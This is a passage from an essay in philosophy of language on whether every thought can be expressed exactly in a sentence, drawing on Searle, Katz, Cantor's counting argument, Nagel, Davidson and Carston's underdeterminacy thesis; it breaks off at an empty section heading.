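# Why a Sentence Can Only Approximate a Thought: Human Concepts, Animal Minds and Language Models

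## What do "thought", "concept" and "express" mean?

Philosophers and linguists have long asked whether language can express everything that people think. For example, two friends are at dinner when one of them, Ana, glances at the clock. "You think we're going to miss the last train," her friend says. "Roughly, yes," says Ana. The friend's sentence is close enough that they both look for their coats, but it may not be exactly what Ana was thinking. Perhaps she thought only that they had little time left to catch the train, or that they would miss it if the bill took as long as the food had. If asked again, she might prefer one of those sentences but still say it was only roughly right.

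The general claim is that for any thought, someone can find a sentence that roughly says it, but perhaps no sentence says it exactly. Both parts have some appeal. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1969 that "whatever can be meant can be said." Kuzeev, discussing ineffability, sets this beside an equally strong intuition that language must have built-in limits, since people sometimes can't find the words. Whether both parts can be true depends on what "thought", "says" and "exactly" mean.

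### Thoughts and their contents

A thought is a mental state whose content can be right or wrong about something. If Ana believes that she and her friend will miss the train, whether she is right depends on the timetable and the waiter. Having a thought in this sense is different from talking to oneself. Long before she looked at the clock, Ana believed that trains stop running at night, without reciting it to herself.

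Some psychological research suggests that even a conscious thought can come without words. In Descriptive Experience Sampling, a method developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and colleagues, people carry a device that beeps at random moments, and they note what was in their minds just before each beep. *The Nature of Unsymbolized Thinking* (Gregory, 2018) describes one kind of experience that participants allegedly report, in which they have a particular, definite thought but are not aware of any words, images or other symbols that convey it. *The activity view of inner speech* gives the example of a person who wonders whether a friend will be driving his car or his truck, with no words for this in her head and no picture of the friend or of either vehicle. A participant known as Jane, in *What goes on in the resting-state?*, wondered whether it is possible to do two things at once,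 100%. She reported no words, though she was quite specific about the "100%" and the "at once". Participants put such thoughts into sentences later, in an interview where, according to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling*, they and the investigators work together to clarify the language. Researchers disagree about whether this wordless thinking is real, but the definition of a thought does not depend on the answer, because it leaves open what a thought is made of.

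The content of a thought is what the thought represents, and sentences have contents as well. Philosophers often call the content a proposition, meaning whatever "Snow is white" shares with "La neige est blanche". Different kinds of mental state can have the same content. Ana may believe that she and her friend will miss their train, her friend may fear that they will, and their host, who enjoys their company, may want them to. Believing, fearing and wanting are propositional attitudes. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett (1996) splits a report of a propositional attitude into three parts: whoever has the attitude, the attitude itself (believing, wanting, wondering) and its content, which usually follows the word "that" or "whether". If Ana and her friend catch their train, the content is false, which makes Ana's belief mistaken but not the host's wish.

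A concept is a way of sorting or picking out things, and the same concept can be part of many different thoughts. Ana's concept of a train is part of her belief about tonight, her regret at having sold her car and any question she has about the fare. Her concepts also limit how someone else may state what she thinks. Suppose a man believes that his car is in the driveway. A physicist could accurately describe the state of affairs that makes this belief true in terms of particles and forces, but that description would misstate the belief, because the man does not think of his car in that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) draws from cases like this the widely held rule that a statement of what someone thinks should use only concepts that the thinker has. Some philosophers relax the rule for perception, and for infants and animals that may have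 no concepts.

### The same things, picked out in different ways

Two different concepts can apply to exactly the same things. Dennett uses the example of an equilateral triangle, which has three equal sides, and an equiangular triangle, which has three equal angles. Every triangle with one of these properties also has the other, so the two terms have the same extension, which is the set of things a term applies to. They differ in intension, which Dennett explains as the particular way a term picks those things out, in this case by sides or by angles. In four-sided figures, the two properties can occur separately. A square pushed over into a diamond keeps its equal sides but loses its equal angles, and an oblong has equal angles without equal sides.

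Logicians often use "intension" in a technical sense that is too coarse for this example. As the philosopher Berto states it, an intension in this sense is a function from possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) to extensions. Given a world, the function returns whatever the term applies to there. "The president of the United States in 1995" returns Bill Clinton for the actual world and somebody else for a world in which Clinton lost the 1992 election. "Chelsea Clinton's father" could return Clinton for both worlds, so the two terms have different intensions even in this sense. But no possible world contains a triangle with equal sides and unequal angles. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" therefore return the same set for every world, and since functions that always give the same output are the same function, the two terms have the same intension.

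The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) makes the same point with whole sentences. "2+2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in all possible worlds, yet they do not seem to mean the same thing, since only the first is about what two and two add up to. A distinction between contents that are true in exactly the same worlds is called hyperintensional. "Fine-grained" is a plainer and slightly broader term for a way of distinguishing contents that pick out the same things in different ways.

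Beliefs appear to be fine-grained, which is why reports of belief are so sensitive to wording. A pupil who has just measured the three sides of a triangle believes that it is equilateral. If she has never considered its angles, it is false, or at least badly misleading, to say that she believes it is equiangular, even though every equilateral triangle is. In most other contexts, replacing one term with another for the same thing does not affect truth. Anything true of the number 16, for instance, is also true of 4². But in a report of what somebody believes or knows, such a replacement can turn a truth into a falsehood. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* discusses this feature under the name of referential opacity. LibreTexts' *Propositional attitudes* gives the example of Mary, who can know that Mark Twain wrote *The Prince and the Pauper* without knowing that Samuel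 Clemens did, although Twain was Clemens.

The German logician Gottlob Frege first posed this puzzle in 1892, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains the reasoning using Superman. Lois Lane sincerely accepts both "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". If people believe what they sincerely accept and understand, she has both beliefs. If the two names were also interchangeable in reports of belief, Lois would believe of Clark Kent both that he is strong and that he is not, which would make her irrational. But she just doesn't know that Clark Kent and Superman are the same man. The report must therefore depend on something besides the man himself, which for Frege was the way the thinker represents him. The way a thinker represents someone also matters for explaining what people do. In an example Dennett retells, Brutus stabs the man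 on his left because he recognizes him as Caesar, and would not have stabbed him if he had taken him for Cassius.

However, not every true report copies the thinker's way of picking things out. Bob Smith can truly say, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics," even though Alice does not think of Smith as "I". A bystander who points at Clark Kent and says "Lois believes that he is strong" need not match Lois's point of view either. Frege's simple account has trouble with such cases, and the later philosopher Saul Kripke blamed the whole puzzle on a flaw in the practice of reporting beliefs. Either way, a true report of a belief may not give its exact content.

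### Expressing a thought and describing it

A sentence expresses a thought if it has the same content as the thought. To describe a thought is to state facts about it, such as its causes and effects, without sharing its content. If Ana thought that they were going to miss the last train, "We are going to miss the last train" expresses her thought, while "Seeing the clock caused it, and it made her look for her coat" describes it. Dennett uses this distinction to argue that people might completely describe what a dog thinks about its dish even if no sentence expresses it.

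In this sense, only sentences express thoughts. People can also communicate by pointing, drawing or changing their tone of voice, and Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, distinguishes what speakers can communicate by any means from what the sentences of their language mean. Ana might have told her friend everything he needed to know by tapping a wristwatch, but the tap would not have been a sentence with the content of her thought.

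"Exactly" also needs a limit, since a sentence has many properties besides its content. The philosopher Jerrold Katz, whose work on translation Enos examines in detail, ranked the demands a translator might try to meet. The lowest is sameness of meaning, which any translation must preserve. Next come sameness of grammatical structure, then of sound (such as rhyme and meter), and finally of connotation. An exact expression of a thought has to meet only the lowest demand. How hard that is depends on how finely one distinguishes contents. Dennett asks whether "Bill hit Sam" and "Sam was hit by Bill" express one proposition or two, and considers a simple test, which counts them as two if somebody could believe one without believing the other. The test is hard to apply to a thinker who speaks another language or has no language.

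### Three readings of "every thought can be expressed"

Effability is the thesis that for every thought there is some sentence that expresses it. People who say that every thought can be expressed may mean this, something weaker or something much stronger. Three readings are worth keeping apart:

- (a) Every language has a sentence close enough to the thought for a given purpose.
- (b) Some possible or extended language has a sentence that expresses the thought exactly.
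- (c) Every existing language has a sentence that expresses the thought exactly.

Reading (a) uses "expressed" loosely, since a sentence that is only close to a thought does not have the same content. It resembles Weak Effability, a principle the linguist Edward Keenan proposed in the 1970s. Enos quotes Keenan as saying that language can express anything thinkable with "enough precision for efficient communication". Keenan's example of a sentence that leaves something out for efficiency is "John told Bill that he was sick". It doesn't specify which man is sick, but listeners normally work that out from the context.

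For (b), it does not matter if no language has the right sentence yet. Searle allowed that an existing language might be unable to express a thought, but said one could then "enrich the language by introducing new terms or other devices into it" (quoted in Wilson's *Speech Acts*, a review of Searle's book of that name). *The unthinkable and the ineffable* (Pruss, 2025) gives a short way to do this. Suppose that Alice is now thinking about one fact and no other. If we stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence whose content is that fact, the extended language has a sentence for it. Pruss calls an extension weak if it explains the new expression entirely in words speakers already have, as mathematicians explain "continuous" using "limit". A strong extension needs something outside language, such as pointing at a sample. Reading (b) permits both.

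Katz defended (c), or something very close to it. According to his Principle of Effability, every natural language has a sentence for every proposition, and by propositions he meant the contents of all the thoughts that anyone could in principle think. But it is unclear what he would count as an "existing" language. He imagined a Pacific islander who studies physics in America, then goes home and introduces many new words to explain it. Katz thought the islander's language would still be the same language, just as English remained English through the rise of modern science. If a language already contains, in some sense, every word its speakers might one day add, (b) and (c) are hard to tell apart. Keenan held that the dispute was about languages "as they stand", and the two readings differ only if we follow him and consider a language with its current vocabulary.

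On that understanding, (c) is the most demanding of the three. It implies (a), because an exact sentence is close enough for any purpose, and it implies (b), because an existing language is a possible one. Neither (a) nor (b) implies (c). Arithmetic offers an analogy. No fraction equals the square root of 2, but for any margin of error, however small, some fraction falls within it. For example, 1.4 is close, 1.41 is closer and 1.414 is closer again. In this analogy, the fractions are the sentences of a language, the square root of 2 is a thought, and the margin of error is what a particular purpose can tolerate. Then (a) holds for that thought but (c) fails. Adding the symbol √2 to the notation gives the number an exact name, which is the kind of extension that (b) allows.

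So it is consistent to say that some sentence roughly captures each thought and that perhaps none captures it exactly. The two statements would conflict only if a purpose allowed no difference between sentence and thought, because (a) would then require the same exact match as (c). Ana's purpose was to catch a train, and for that the sentence could differ a good deal from the thought.

The second half of the claim can be modest or bold. A single thought for which one existing language has no exact sentence would refute (c), even if another language has such a sentence or speakers could add the missing word. Refuting (b) would require a thought that no possible language could express exactly, however far its speakers extended it.

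## Is there a sentence for every thought?

Searle and Katz both thought there is a sentence for every thought, but they made different claims. Searle's principle of expressibility is that whatever can be meant can be said, where what is meant is what a speaker intends to convey. He allowed speakers to enrich their language, so the principle supports reading (b). Navarro-Reyes (2009) points out in *Can We Say What We Mean?* that the speaker need not know the right expression even if her language has one, since she could learn it. Searle wrote that any limit her language does have is "a contingent fact and not a necessary truth".

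Searle needed the principle because people often mean something other than what their words mean. Suppose a waiter tells Ana's friend that the kitchen has lost his order, and the friend replies, "Wonderful." If the principle is true, another sentence, perhaps "That is bad news," literally means what he meant. Searle could then study the rules for literal sentences and treat irony and metaphor as departures from them. The literal sentence may affect the waiter differently, but it only needs to have the same content as what the friend meant. Navarro-Reyes adds that a literal version may also lose some vagueness. This loss is harder to dismiss, because the speaker may have meant to be vague.

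Searle considered the principle analytic, or true just because of what "mean" and "say" mean. Navarro-Reyes reconstructs an argument that no example could refute it, because giving one would require saying which content is inexpressible, and that seems to require expressing it. But a description such as "the insight that the monk had on the ninth day of his fast" can pick out a thought without expressing it. Hofweber (2016), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, makes a similar point about facts. Nobody can truthfully complete the sentence "The fact that ... is inexpressible", but there may be general reasons to believe that such facts exist. A critic might therefore refute Searle with a general argument, without having to state an inexpressible thought.

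Hofweber observes that people who say "I can't tell you how happy I am to see you" usually can, since "very, very happy" describes the degree well enough. The words only fail to make the listener feel the same way. A harder case is Mary, a scientist imagined by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who has learned every physical fact about color without leaving a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something that nobody could have told her. Fraissler (2021), in *Thought, Language, and Reasoning*, considers Mary and metaphor as possible counterexamples to Searle's principle and still finds good reason to accept it. One defense is that Mary can now say, "Red looks like this." A colleague who is still in the room won't understand her, but the principle requires only that some sentence express her thought, not that everyone understand it.

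### Katz and the speaker at a loss for words

Katz's principle of effability, that every natural language has a sentence for every proposition, comes much closer to reading (c). *Universals in semantics* (von Fintel and Matthewson, 2008) discusses it together with his principle of translatability, that whatever a sentence means in one language, some sentence in every other language means too. Effability implies translatability, because if each language can express everything, each can express whatever the others do. A single untranslatable sentence would therefore refute both principles. But perfect translation between all languages wouldn't prove effability, since there might be propositions that no language can express.

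Katz answered the objection that people are often lost for words by arguing that this shows a limit of the speaker, not of the language. He relied on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of her language, and performance, what she does with it on a given occasion. English has the word "reimburse" even if Ana can't think of it while splitting the bill and only remembers it on the train.

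He gave a related answer to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had doubted that anyone could translate "Neutrinos lack mass" into the language of an imagined jungle people without coining words or bending old ones. According to Katz, that would just be a temporary gap in vocabulary. (Physicists have since found that neutrinos do have mass, but a false sentence can still express a thought exactly.)

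Katz's first reply is right that a speaker's silence is poor evidence that the language has no suitable sentence, but it is no evidence that the language has one either. If Ana rejects every sentence she tries during the whole journey, she may have overlooked the right one, or English may not contain it. Katz could always blame the speaker, which makes his principle hard to test. His second reply, like his story of the Pacific islander, supports (b), but it supports (c) only if a language already includes words that its speakers have yet to invent.

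### Counterexamples from translation

*Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* (2024) defends Katz's principle of effability on the ground that every attempt to find a counterexample has failed. On this view, the principle can't be proved, but one good counterexample would refute it. If the principle is true, there could never have been a "protolanguage" able to express only part of what other languages can. But the linguists von Fintel and Matthewson conclude, as Keenan did, that the principle is false in its strongest form.

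Keenan's argument depends on presupposition, which is what a speaker takes for granted in using a sentence. "Ana has stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke, and so does "Ana hasn't stopped smoking." Keenan argued that a translation must keep the original's presuppositions as well as what it asserts. He gave the example of a Hebrew sentence that reads, word for word, roughly as "That is the woman that I know the man that gave her the book." English grammar doesn't allow this construction. One of Katz's suggested translations was "This is the woman who received a book from the man I know." But von Fintel and Matthewson reply that this changes the presupposition. The Hebrew speaker takes for granted that one particular man gave the woman the book, whereas the English speaker takes for granted that there is one particular man she knows.

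Their other examples vary in strength. Burushaski, a language of Pakistan, has one word for a sibling of the same sex, *cho*, and another for a sibling of the opposite sex, *yas*. A storyteller can mention her *cho* throughout and reveal only at the end that both are women. An English translator would struggle to keep this secret, because "my same-sex sibling" sounds so odd that readers would suspect something. But the English phrase seems to have the right content, and Katz never required a translation to sound natural.

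Pirahã, spoken in the Brazilian Amazon, is a less clear case. The linguist Daniel Everett reported that it has no word for "most". The Pirahã sentence he translates as "We ate most of the fish" more literally means that the speakers ate "a bigness of fish" and left "a smallness". Von Fintel and Matthewson think this could express the same proposition in other words. But if a group eats 51 fish out of 100, they have eaten most of them, and the 49 left are hardly "a smallness". So although the Pirahã sentence would work for nearly any meal, the two sentences may not be true in exactly the same cases.

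Some words also express an attitude or a social relation. In French, *tu* and *vous* both mean "you", but the choice between them indicates the speaker's social relation to the person addressed. Enos doubts that English has an equivalent for a sentence containing *tu*, since a long definition can't simply replace the pronoun. Insults are hard to paraphrase even within one language. The linguist Christopher Potts, whom von Fintel and Matthewson quote, says of words like "bastard" that "speakers are never fully satisfied when they paraphrase expressive content". Whether these examples count against Katz depends on whether the content of a sentence includes such attitudes and relations. The thought that a man is a bastard may include contempt for him, or the contempt may accompany a plainer thought.

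A weaker claim than exact translatability is that all languages can match one another's core truth conditions, meaning the circumstances in which a sentence is true, while differing in presuppositions and expressive meaning. von Fintel and Matthewson find this reasonable but aren't sure anyone can state it precisely enough to make it more than "a warm and fuzzy feeling". It would also fall short of (c), since a translation could match the truth conditions and still lose a fine-grained difference like the one between "equilateral" and "equiangular".

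Enos concludes that the question about translation is badly posed because languages such as "French" and "English" have no definite boundaries. Enos would rather ask about what Chomsky called an I-language, the system inside one speaker's mind. A speaker's I-language grows when she learns a word, so she may gain an exact sentence for a thought that had none before.

None of these counterexamples undermines (b), because English speakers could borrow *cho*, or adopt a new kind of relative clause and use it as Hebrew speakers do. Mathematics poses a more general challenge to Searle and Katz.

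### More properties than sentences

Any written language has a finite alphabet, and each of its sentences has a finite length. In principle, we could list all the strings of one letter in alphabetical order, then all the strings of two letters, and so on. Every sentence would have a numbered place on the list. Mathematicians call a collection countable if we can number its members this way.

The properties of an infinite collection are not countable. A property of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, such as being even, is here any way of dividing them into those that have it and those that don't. Suppose we have a numbered list of sentences, each of which picks out one property. We can construct a property that is missing from the list. The number 1 has the new property exactly when it lacks the first property on the list, 2 has it exactly when it lacks the second, and so on. The new property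 differs from the first property on the number 1, from the second on the number 2, and so on, so it is not on the list, even if the list is endless. Georg Cantor proved in 1891 that any collection, finite or infinite, has more properties in this sense than members. Since sentences are countable and the properties of the whole numbers are not, most of these properties have no sentence that picks them out.

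The last paragraph seems to describe the new property in English. If it does, and the list contains every English description of a property, then that description is on the list, perhaps at place 5,000. The number 5,000 would then have the property exactly if it lacked it, which is impossible. Hofweber (2005), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, takes such results to reveal a paradox about languages that can talk about their own sentences, which every theory of language has to deal with, and not a limit on what English speakers can express. The counting argument doesn't rely on any one example, because people have only countably many descriptions, however cleverly they describe individual properties.

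Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, use the argument with the possible internal states of a language model as the collection, and they also give a finite version. If there are N possible states, there are 2 to the power N properties, because each property either includes or leaves out each state. Suppose that tomorrow can only be dry, rainy or snowy. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 properties. Raclavský (2026), in *Inexpressible Propositions and Limits*, follows the common practice in logic of treating a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and if we count the three kinds of weather as three worlds, the eight properties are eight propositions:

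| States included | Proposition |
|---|---|
| none | It will be neither dry, rainy nor snowy |
| dry | It will be dry |
| rainy | It will rain |
| snowy | It will snow |
| dry, rainy | It won't snow |
| dry, snowy | It won't rain |
| rainy, snowy | It won't be dry |
| all three | It will be dry, rainy or snowy |

Short sentences are enough for three states, but with 1,000 states, the number of properties has 302 digits. Each property can still be described by listing the states it includes, but most of these descriptions are long. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 27 to the power 200 strings of up to 200 characters, a number with 287 digits. Even if each string described a different property, they would cover fewer than one property in 500 trillion.

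So in the finite case the problem is length. Hofweber's example of a fact too long to state is the distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances. Nobody could live long enough to state them all, although any one of them is easy to state. Hofweber calls a fact this long de facto ineffable, and distinguishes it from facts that people couldn't state or think even with unlimited time and memory. Only the infinite version of the counting argument suggests that there would be too few sentences even with unlimited time.

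One reply is that the argument wrongly gives each sentence a single content. "I'll have another one of those" expresses different thoughts in a bar and in a bakery. Hofweber separates three things that people may mean when they call a property expressible, and illustrates them with the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi:

- A language may have a phrase that expresses the property in every context. Ancient Greek presumably had none.
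- Its speakers may have been in some context where one of their phrases expressed it. Speakers of Ancient Greek never were, as they had no Diet Pepsi.
- There may be some possible context where a phrase would express it. If somebody had put a glass of Diet Pepsi in front of Plato, he could have pointed at it and said, in Greek, "tasting better than this".

In the third sense, one phrase can express as many properties as there are things for "this" to stand for. For example, there are uncountably many real numbers, which include √2, π and every other number with an endless decimal expansion, and for each of them there is the property of being larger than it. "Larger than this" would express all of these properties if "this" could stand for any real number. Hofweber suspects that all human languages are equal in this third sense, so that whatever anyone can say in some context, a speaker of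 any other language could say in the right context. Unlike Searle's claim, this one compares speakers with one another and leaves open whether they can say everything they think.

The weak point in Hofweber's reply is how anyone would point to one real number among uncountably many. He lets the context supply any object, even one that no speaker could single out, so his reply is partly about contexts that could never occur. This matters less for thoughts, because if Ana is thinking about a particular number, she has already singled it out in some way and can call it "this" or name it.

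The counting argument doesn't refute (b), even without words like "this". It shows that no single language with finite sentences, each with a fixed content, can cover an uncountable collection. But (b) requires only that each thought be expressible in some possible language, which can differ from thought to thought, and any member of the collection that somebody manages to think about can have a name in some language.

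A second reply is that an inexpressible property need not be a thought that anybody has. Almost all the ways of dividing up the whole numbers follow no pattern, and no one will ever think of any of them. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar point about models, saying that most of the divisions they count are arbitrary or reflect noise and that the model never uses them. Hofweber notes that if people build their thoughts by combining finitely many concepts in finitely many ways, the possible kinds of thought are countable too, and there would be as many sentences as thoughts.

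Even if there were as many sentences as thoughts, some thoughts might have no sentence that expresses them. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, yet no even number equals 3. And if some thoughts vary continuously, as the height of mercury in a thermometer does, there may be uncountably many possible thoughts after all. Counting alone can't settle whether a particular thought of Ana's is expressible. But if Katz's propositions include one for each real number, they outnumber the sentences of any one language, so no language could have a context-free sentence for every proposition.

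### Thoughts beyond human reach

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that reality may include things that humans could never conceive of, however long they studied. Our capacity to think comes from our nature, and nothing guarantees that it extends to everything there is. Hofweber gives two arguments of this kind, citing Nagel for both. First, human minds evolved to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, some of which our ancestors needed to eat and others to avoid. Very small things behave quite differently, so it would be surprising if such minds were suited to all of reality. Second, a honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can easily imagine beings whose thoughts are beyond us in the same way that ours are beyond the bee.

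Hofweber uses an analogy with the integers (the whole numbers, including zero and the negatives) to explain how such limits could exist without anyone running into them. Adding, subtracting or multiplying two integers always gives another integer. From 7 and 8 you get 15, −1 and 56, but never ½. A creature that knew only the integers and these three operations would have no reason to suspect that fractions exist. Similarly, people who can think of an event can usually think of its cause, and then of the cause of that, without reaching anything they can't conceive of.

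A fact that nobody can think does not count as a thought that lacks a sentence. But if one of those superior beings did think it, there would be a thought that no human language expresses. That would refute Katz, whose claim covers the content of any thought that anyone could in principle have. It would not refute (b), because the beings might have a language of their own that expresses the thought.

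The philosopher Donald Davidson denied that the idea of an untranslatable language makes sense. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he attacked the view that different peoples might organize the world through radically different systems of concepts, or schemes. He reasoned that if two groups had different schemes, their languages could not be translated into each other. He then asked how anyone could show that a stream of noises was a language at all if nobody could translate any of it. Davidson thought it would not help to say that the speakers say many true things, because our understanding of truth depends on translation. We explain what it is for "La neige est blanche" to be true by saying, in our own language, that it is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, calling the noises "largely true" does not help us understand what they mean.

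Davidson also considered partial failure, where only some sentences cannot be translated. We can work out what a stranger is talking about only if we assume that she agrees with us about most things. If a few of her sentences then seem bizarre, we may say that she has different concepts or that she has different beliefs, and Davidson thought the evidence would never clearly favor either explanation. His view seems to conflict with Wittgenstein's remark, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." For Davidson, if we had good reason to think the lion was talking, we would already have begun to understand him.

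Nagel replied that some people will never understand more than a typical nine-year-old does. They can't learn Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, or the general theory of relativity. Nagel then imagined a world where everyone is like this. One of their philosophers suggests that there may be truths that none of them could ever grasp. Another, arguing as Davidson does, objects that this is meaningless, since they could never recognize anything as a language in which to state such truths. We know the second philosopher would be wrong, because Maxwell's equations are among the truths they could never grasp. In the same way, there may be truths that no human could ever grasp, even if we can't recognize a language for stating them.

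Davidson could reply that the people in the story share a great deal with physicists. They could chat with one about the weather or dinner and would easily recognize her as a speaker. This is a good answer to a claim of total translation failure, but Nagel needs only a partial failure. Hofweber describes the relevant situation as one where a being has mastered our language and tries as hard as it can to tell us something, but still can't. The physicist is in that position. It is also implausible that she and her listeners merely disagree about electromagnetism, since the listeners have no opinions about it. Davidson shows at most that we could never identify an entirely untranslatable language. To conclude that no such language could exist, he also needs the premise that any language must be recognizable to us as one, and Nagel's story gives us reason to doubt that.

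Hofweber explores another defense of effability, based on what "everything" means. "Everything is expressible" may just sum up an endless list: that snow is white is expressible, that grass is green is expressible, and so on for each sentence of the speaker's language. Every item on the list is true, so the summary is true too. He doesn't claim to have settled whether "everything" works this way in such sentences. Even if it does, the people in Nagel's story could truthfully say "Everything is expressible" in their own language, although Maxwell's equations would still be beyond them. That is a good reason to think that the defense, if it works, answers an easier question than Nagel's.

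Reading (c) therefore fails for languages as they stand, since a language can lack a word such as "neutrino". The Hebrew sentence suggests that differences in grammar can also make it fail. Reading (a) holds up much better, at least for human thoughts. Even the linguists' counterexamples can be paraphrased in English well enough for readers to understand what the paraphrase leaves out. Reading (a) would fail for a thought so far beyond us that no human sentence came close to expressing it.

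Nobody has refuted (b), but it is a weaker claim than it may seem. Pruss's "Xyzzies" has exactly the content of Alice's thought because someone has stipulated that it does. If Alice's friend doesn't already know what she is thinking, the sentence won't help him find out.

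## Do people's own sentences match their thoughts exactly?

Unlike the invented "Xyzzies", ordinary sentences get their meanings from their words and grammar. The linguist Robyn Carston argues that these meanings seldom, and probably never, include everything the speaker means. Hodgson (2018), in *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions*, states her underdeterminacy thesis as "Linguistic meaning underdetermines what is said." Linguistic meaning is what a sentence's words and grammar encode. "What is said" is the proposition that hearers take the speaker to be expressing directly, rather than through hints or irony. If Carston is right, Katz's principle that every language has a sentence for every proposition fails for nearly everything people say.

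### "He's not ready"

Some gaps between a sentence and what its speaker means are familiar. In *Semantic Under-determinacy, Content and Context*, Belleri mentions the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and "today", which refers to whatever day it is said on. Hearers usually fill these gaps without noticing. Carston argues that even then, the sentence doesn't fully capture what the speaker means.

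Belleri uses the sentence "Jill is ready" to show that the meaning of a sentence isn't always enough to determine whether what a speaker says with it is true. Suppose that Ana, still at dinner, says of her friend, "He's not ready." The friend has chosen a dessert but hasn't put on his coat. If Ana is talking to the waiter taking dessert orders, what she says is false. If she is talking to a taxi driver at the door, it is true, even though the words, the man and the moment are the same.

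Belleri rejects the view that "Jill is ready" has a fixed content, that Jill is ready for something or other, and that listeners guess the rest. Belleri's reasons are that the words "for something" are not in the sentence and that nobody is ever ready for no purpose at all. The view works even less well for Ana's sentence. If she meant that there is something her friend isn't ready for, she would be right about almost anyone. If she meant that he isn't ready for anything, she would be wrong, because he was ready to choose a dessert.

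Ana could say more, such as "He's not ready to leave the restaurant." Picazo Jaque (2016) explains why this might not be enough in *La inefabilidad en el lenguaje natural*, using an example from the philosopher Charles Travis. Pia paints the reddish leaves of her Japanese maple green, because she prefers green trees, and says, "The leaves are green." That is true. Later she says the same to a botanist who needs green leaves for research on chlorophyll, and now it is false. She could say more precisely that the leaves are "painted green", but if she used dots of blue and yellow paint that look green only from a distance, it is unclear whether that is true. Likewise, Ana's friend may have his coat on but still owe half the bill, which makes it unclear whether he is "ready to leave the restaurant". Each longer sentence seems to leave a new question open.

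Picazo Jaque accepts that this argument goes case by case, so it can't prove that every sentence leaves something open. Travis seems to make an exception for mathematics, and it is hard to think of "7 is a prime number" being true on one occasion and false on another. But it is easy to find more examples in talk about coats and leaves.

The meaning of a single word can also shift. A diner who says "This steak is raw" normally means that it is undercooked, not that nobody cooked it. Carston's *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide* (2023) explains how a listener works out such a meaning. For example, a woman says that she owes a great deal to her aunt Jane, who was her "real mother". The word "mother" brings to mind general beliefs, such as that a mother is a female parent, that people expect her to love and care for her child, and that some mothers are controlling.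 Because the speaker is expressing gratitude, the belief about love and care is the most useful one. The listener infers that Jane gave the speaker this care, and adjusts the concept to fit. The resulting concept, which Carston writes as MOTHER*, is broader than the usual one because it includes an aunt, and also narrower because it excludes mothers who neglect their children.

### More concepts than words

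In *The Mapping between the Mental and the Public Lexicon* (1998), Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, whose theory of communication Carston builds on, say they think that words correspond to only a fraction of people's concepts. They use "concept" to mean something like a permanent file in the mind, which a person can use in many different thoughts. Most English speakers probably have a concept that covers both uncles and aunts, since they know much the same things about them, but English has no everyday word for it. French, similarly, has no word for "sibling". Sperber and Wilson also argue that the verb "open" can convey indefinitely many concepts, far too many for speakers to have memorized as separate meanings. "Open the bottle" usually means to uncork it, but the speaker might want the bottom sawn off. A person who hears "Open the washing machine" will normally open the lid, but a plumber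 might unscrew the back.

These examples tell us more about words than about sentences. English has no word for the concept of an uncle or aunt, but the phrase "uncle or aunt" expresses it. A plumber who works out what a customer means by "open" needn't keep a special concept of it afterwards. Sperber and Wilson's best candidates for thoughts without sentences are more private. Someone may recognize a certain kind of pain or smell whenever it returns, and draw conclusions from it, without being able to put it into words or get anyone else to grasp it. Their claim is about the languages people actually speak, so it doesn't contradict reading (b), under which the person can give the pain a name.

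### Loose thoughts

Picazo Jaque shows that Carston's conclusion depends on an assumption about thoughts. Three principles can't all be true together:

- The meaning of a sentence doesn't determine the conditions under which it is true.
- The content of a thought is a proposition, which has definite truth conditions of its own.
- For any thought, a competent speaker can find a sentence that encodes it.

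Carston keeps the first two and gives up effability. Travis and Searle give up the second, although Searle held that whatever can be meant can be said. In 1978 Searle argued that "The cat is on the mat" has truth conditions only against a background of assumptions, including that there is gravity. If the cat and the mat were floating in space, we wouldn't know whether to call the sentence true. He thought the same of mental representations. A thought about the cat would then depend on the assumption of gravity as much as the sentence does, and we would have no reason to expect the thought to be more definite.

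Belleri (2014), in *You can say what you think*, also rejects the second principle, at least for some thoughts. If a thought is not fully propositional, a sentence that doesn't express a full proposition can still capture it. For example, a man who wakes to drumming on the roof may think that it is raining without thinking about where. The sentence "It's raining" doesn't specify a place, but it omits nothing he had in mind. Belleri concludes that people can generally say what they think.

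She also defends a graded version of effability. On this view, how determinate a thought is depends on the thinker's aims, interests and information, and what a sentence encodes depends in the same way on the people talking. Ana has a train to catch, so her thought about her friend distinguishes between leaving and eating dessert. It may not distinguish between having his coat on and having it buttoned, because nothing she cares about depends on the buttons. The sentence "He's not ready to leave" is as indefinite about the buttons as her thought is.

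This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that every loose sentence has a precise thought behind it. But to match exactly, the sentence and the thought must leave the same things open, not just be equally loose. If Ana had definitely been thinking about the unpaid bill, "He's not ready to leave" would be too vague for her thought, however little she cared about buttons. Belleri's view allows for exact matches but doesn't show how common they are.

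Still, people often feel that their first attempt at a sentence wasn't quite right, which seems like evidence that they are trying to match a more exact thought. Picazo Jaque argues that we can explain why speakers need to clarify what they meant without supposing that they had an inexpressible thought. When Ana rejects one sentence about the train and prefers another, she might be comparing both with a thought she already had, or she might be making up her mind more precisely than she had before anyone asked. An observer would find it hard to tell which she was doing.

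### Shades without names

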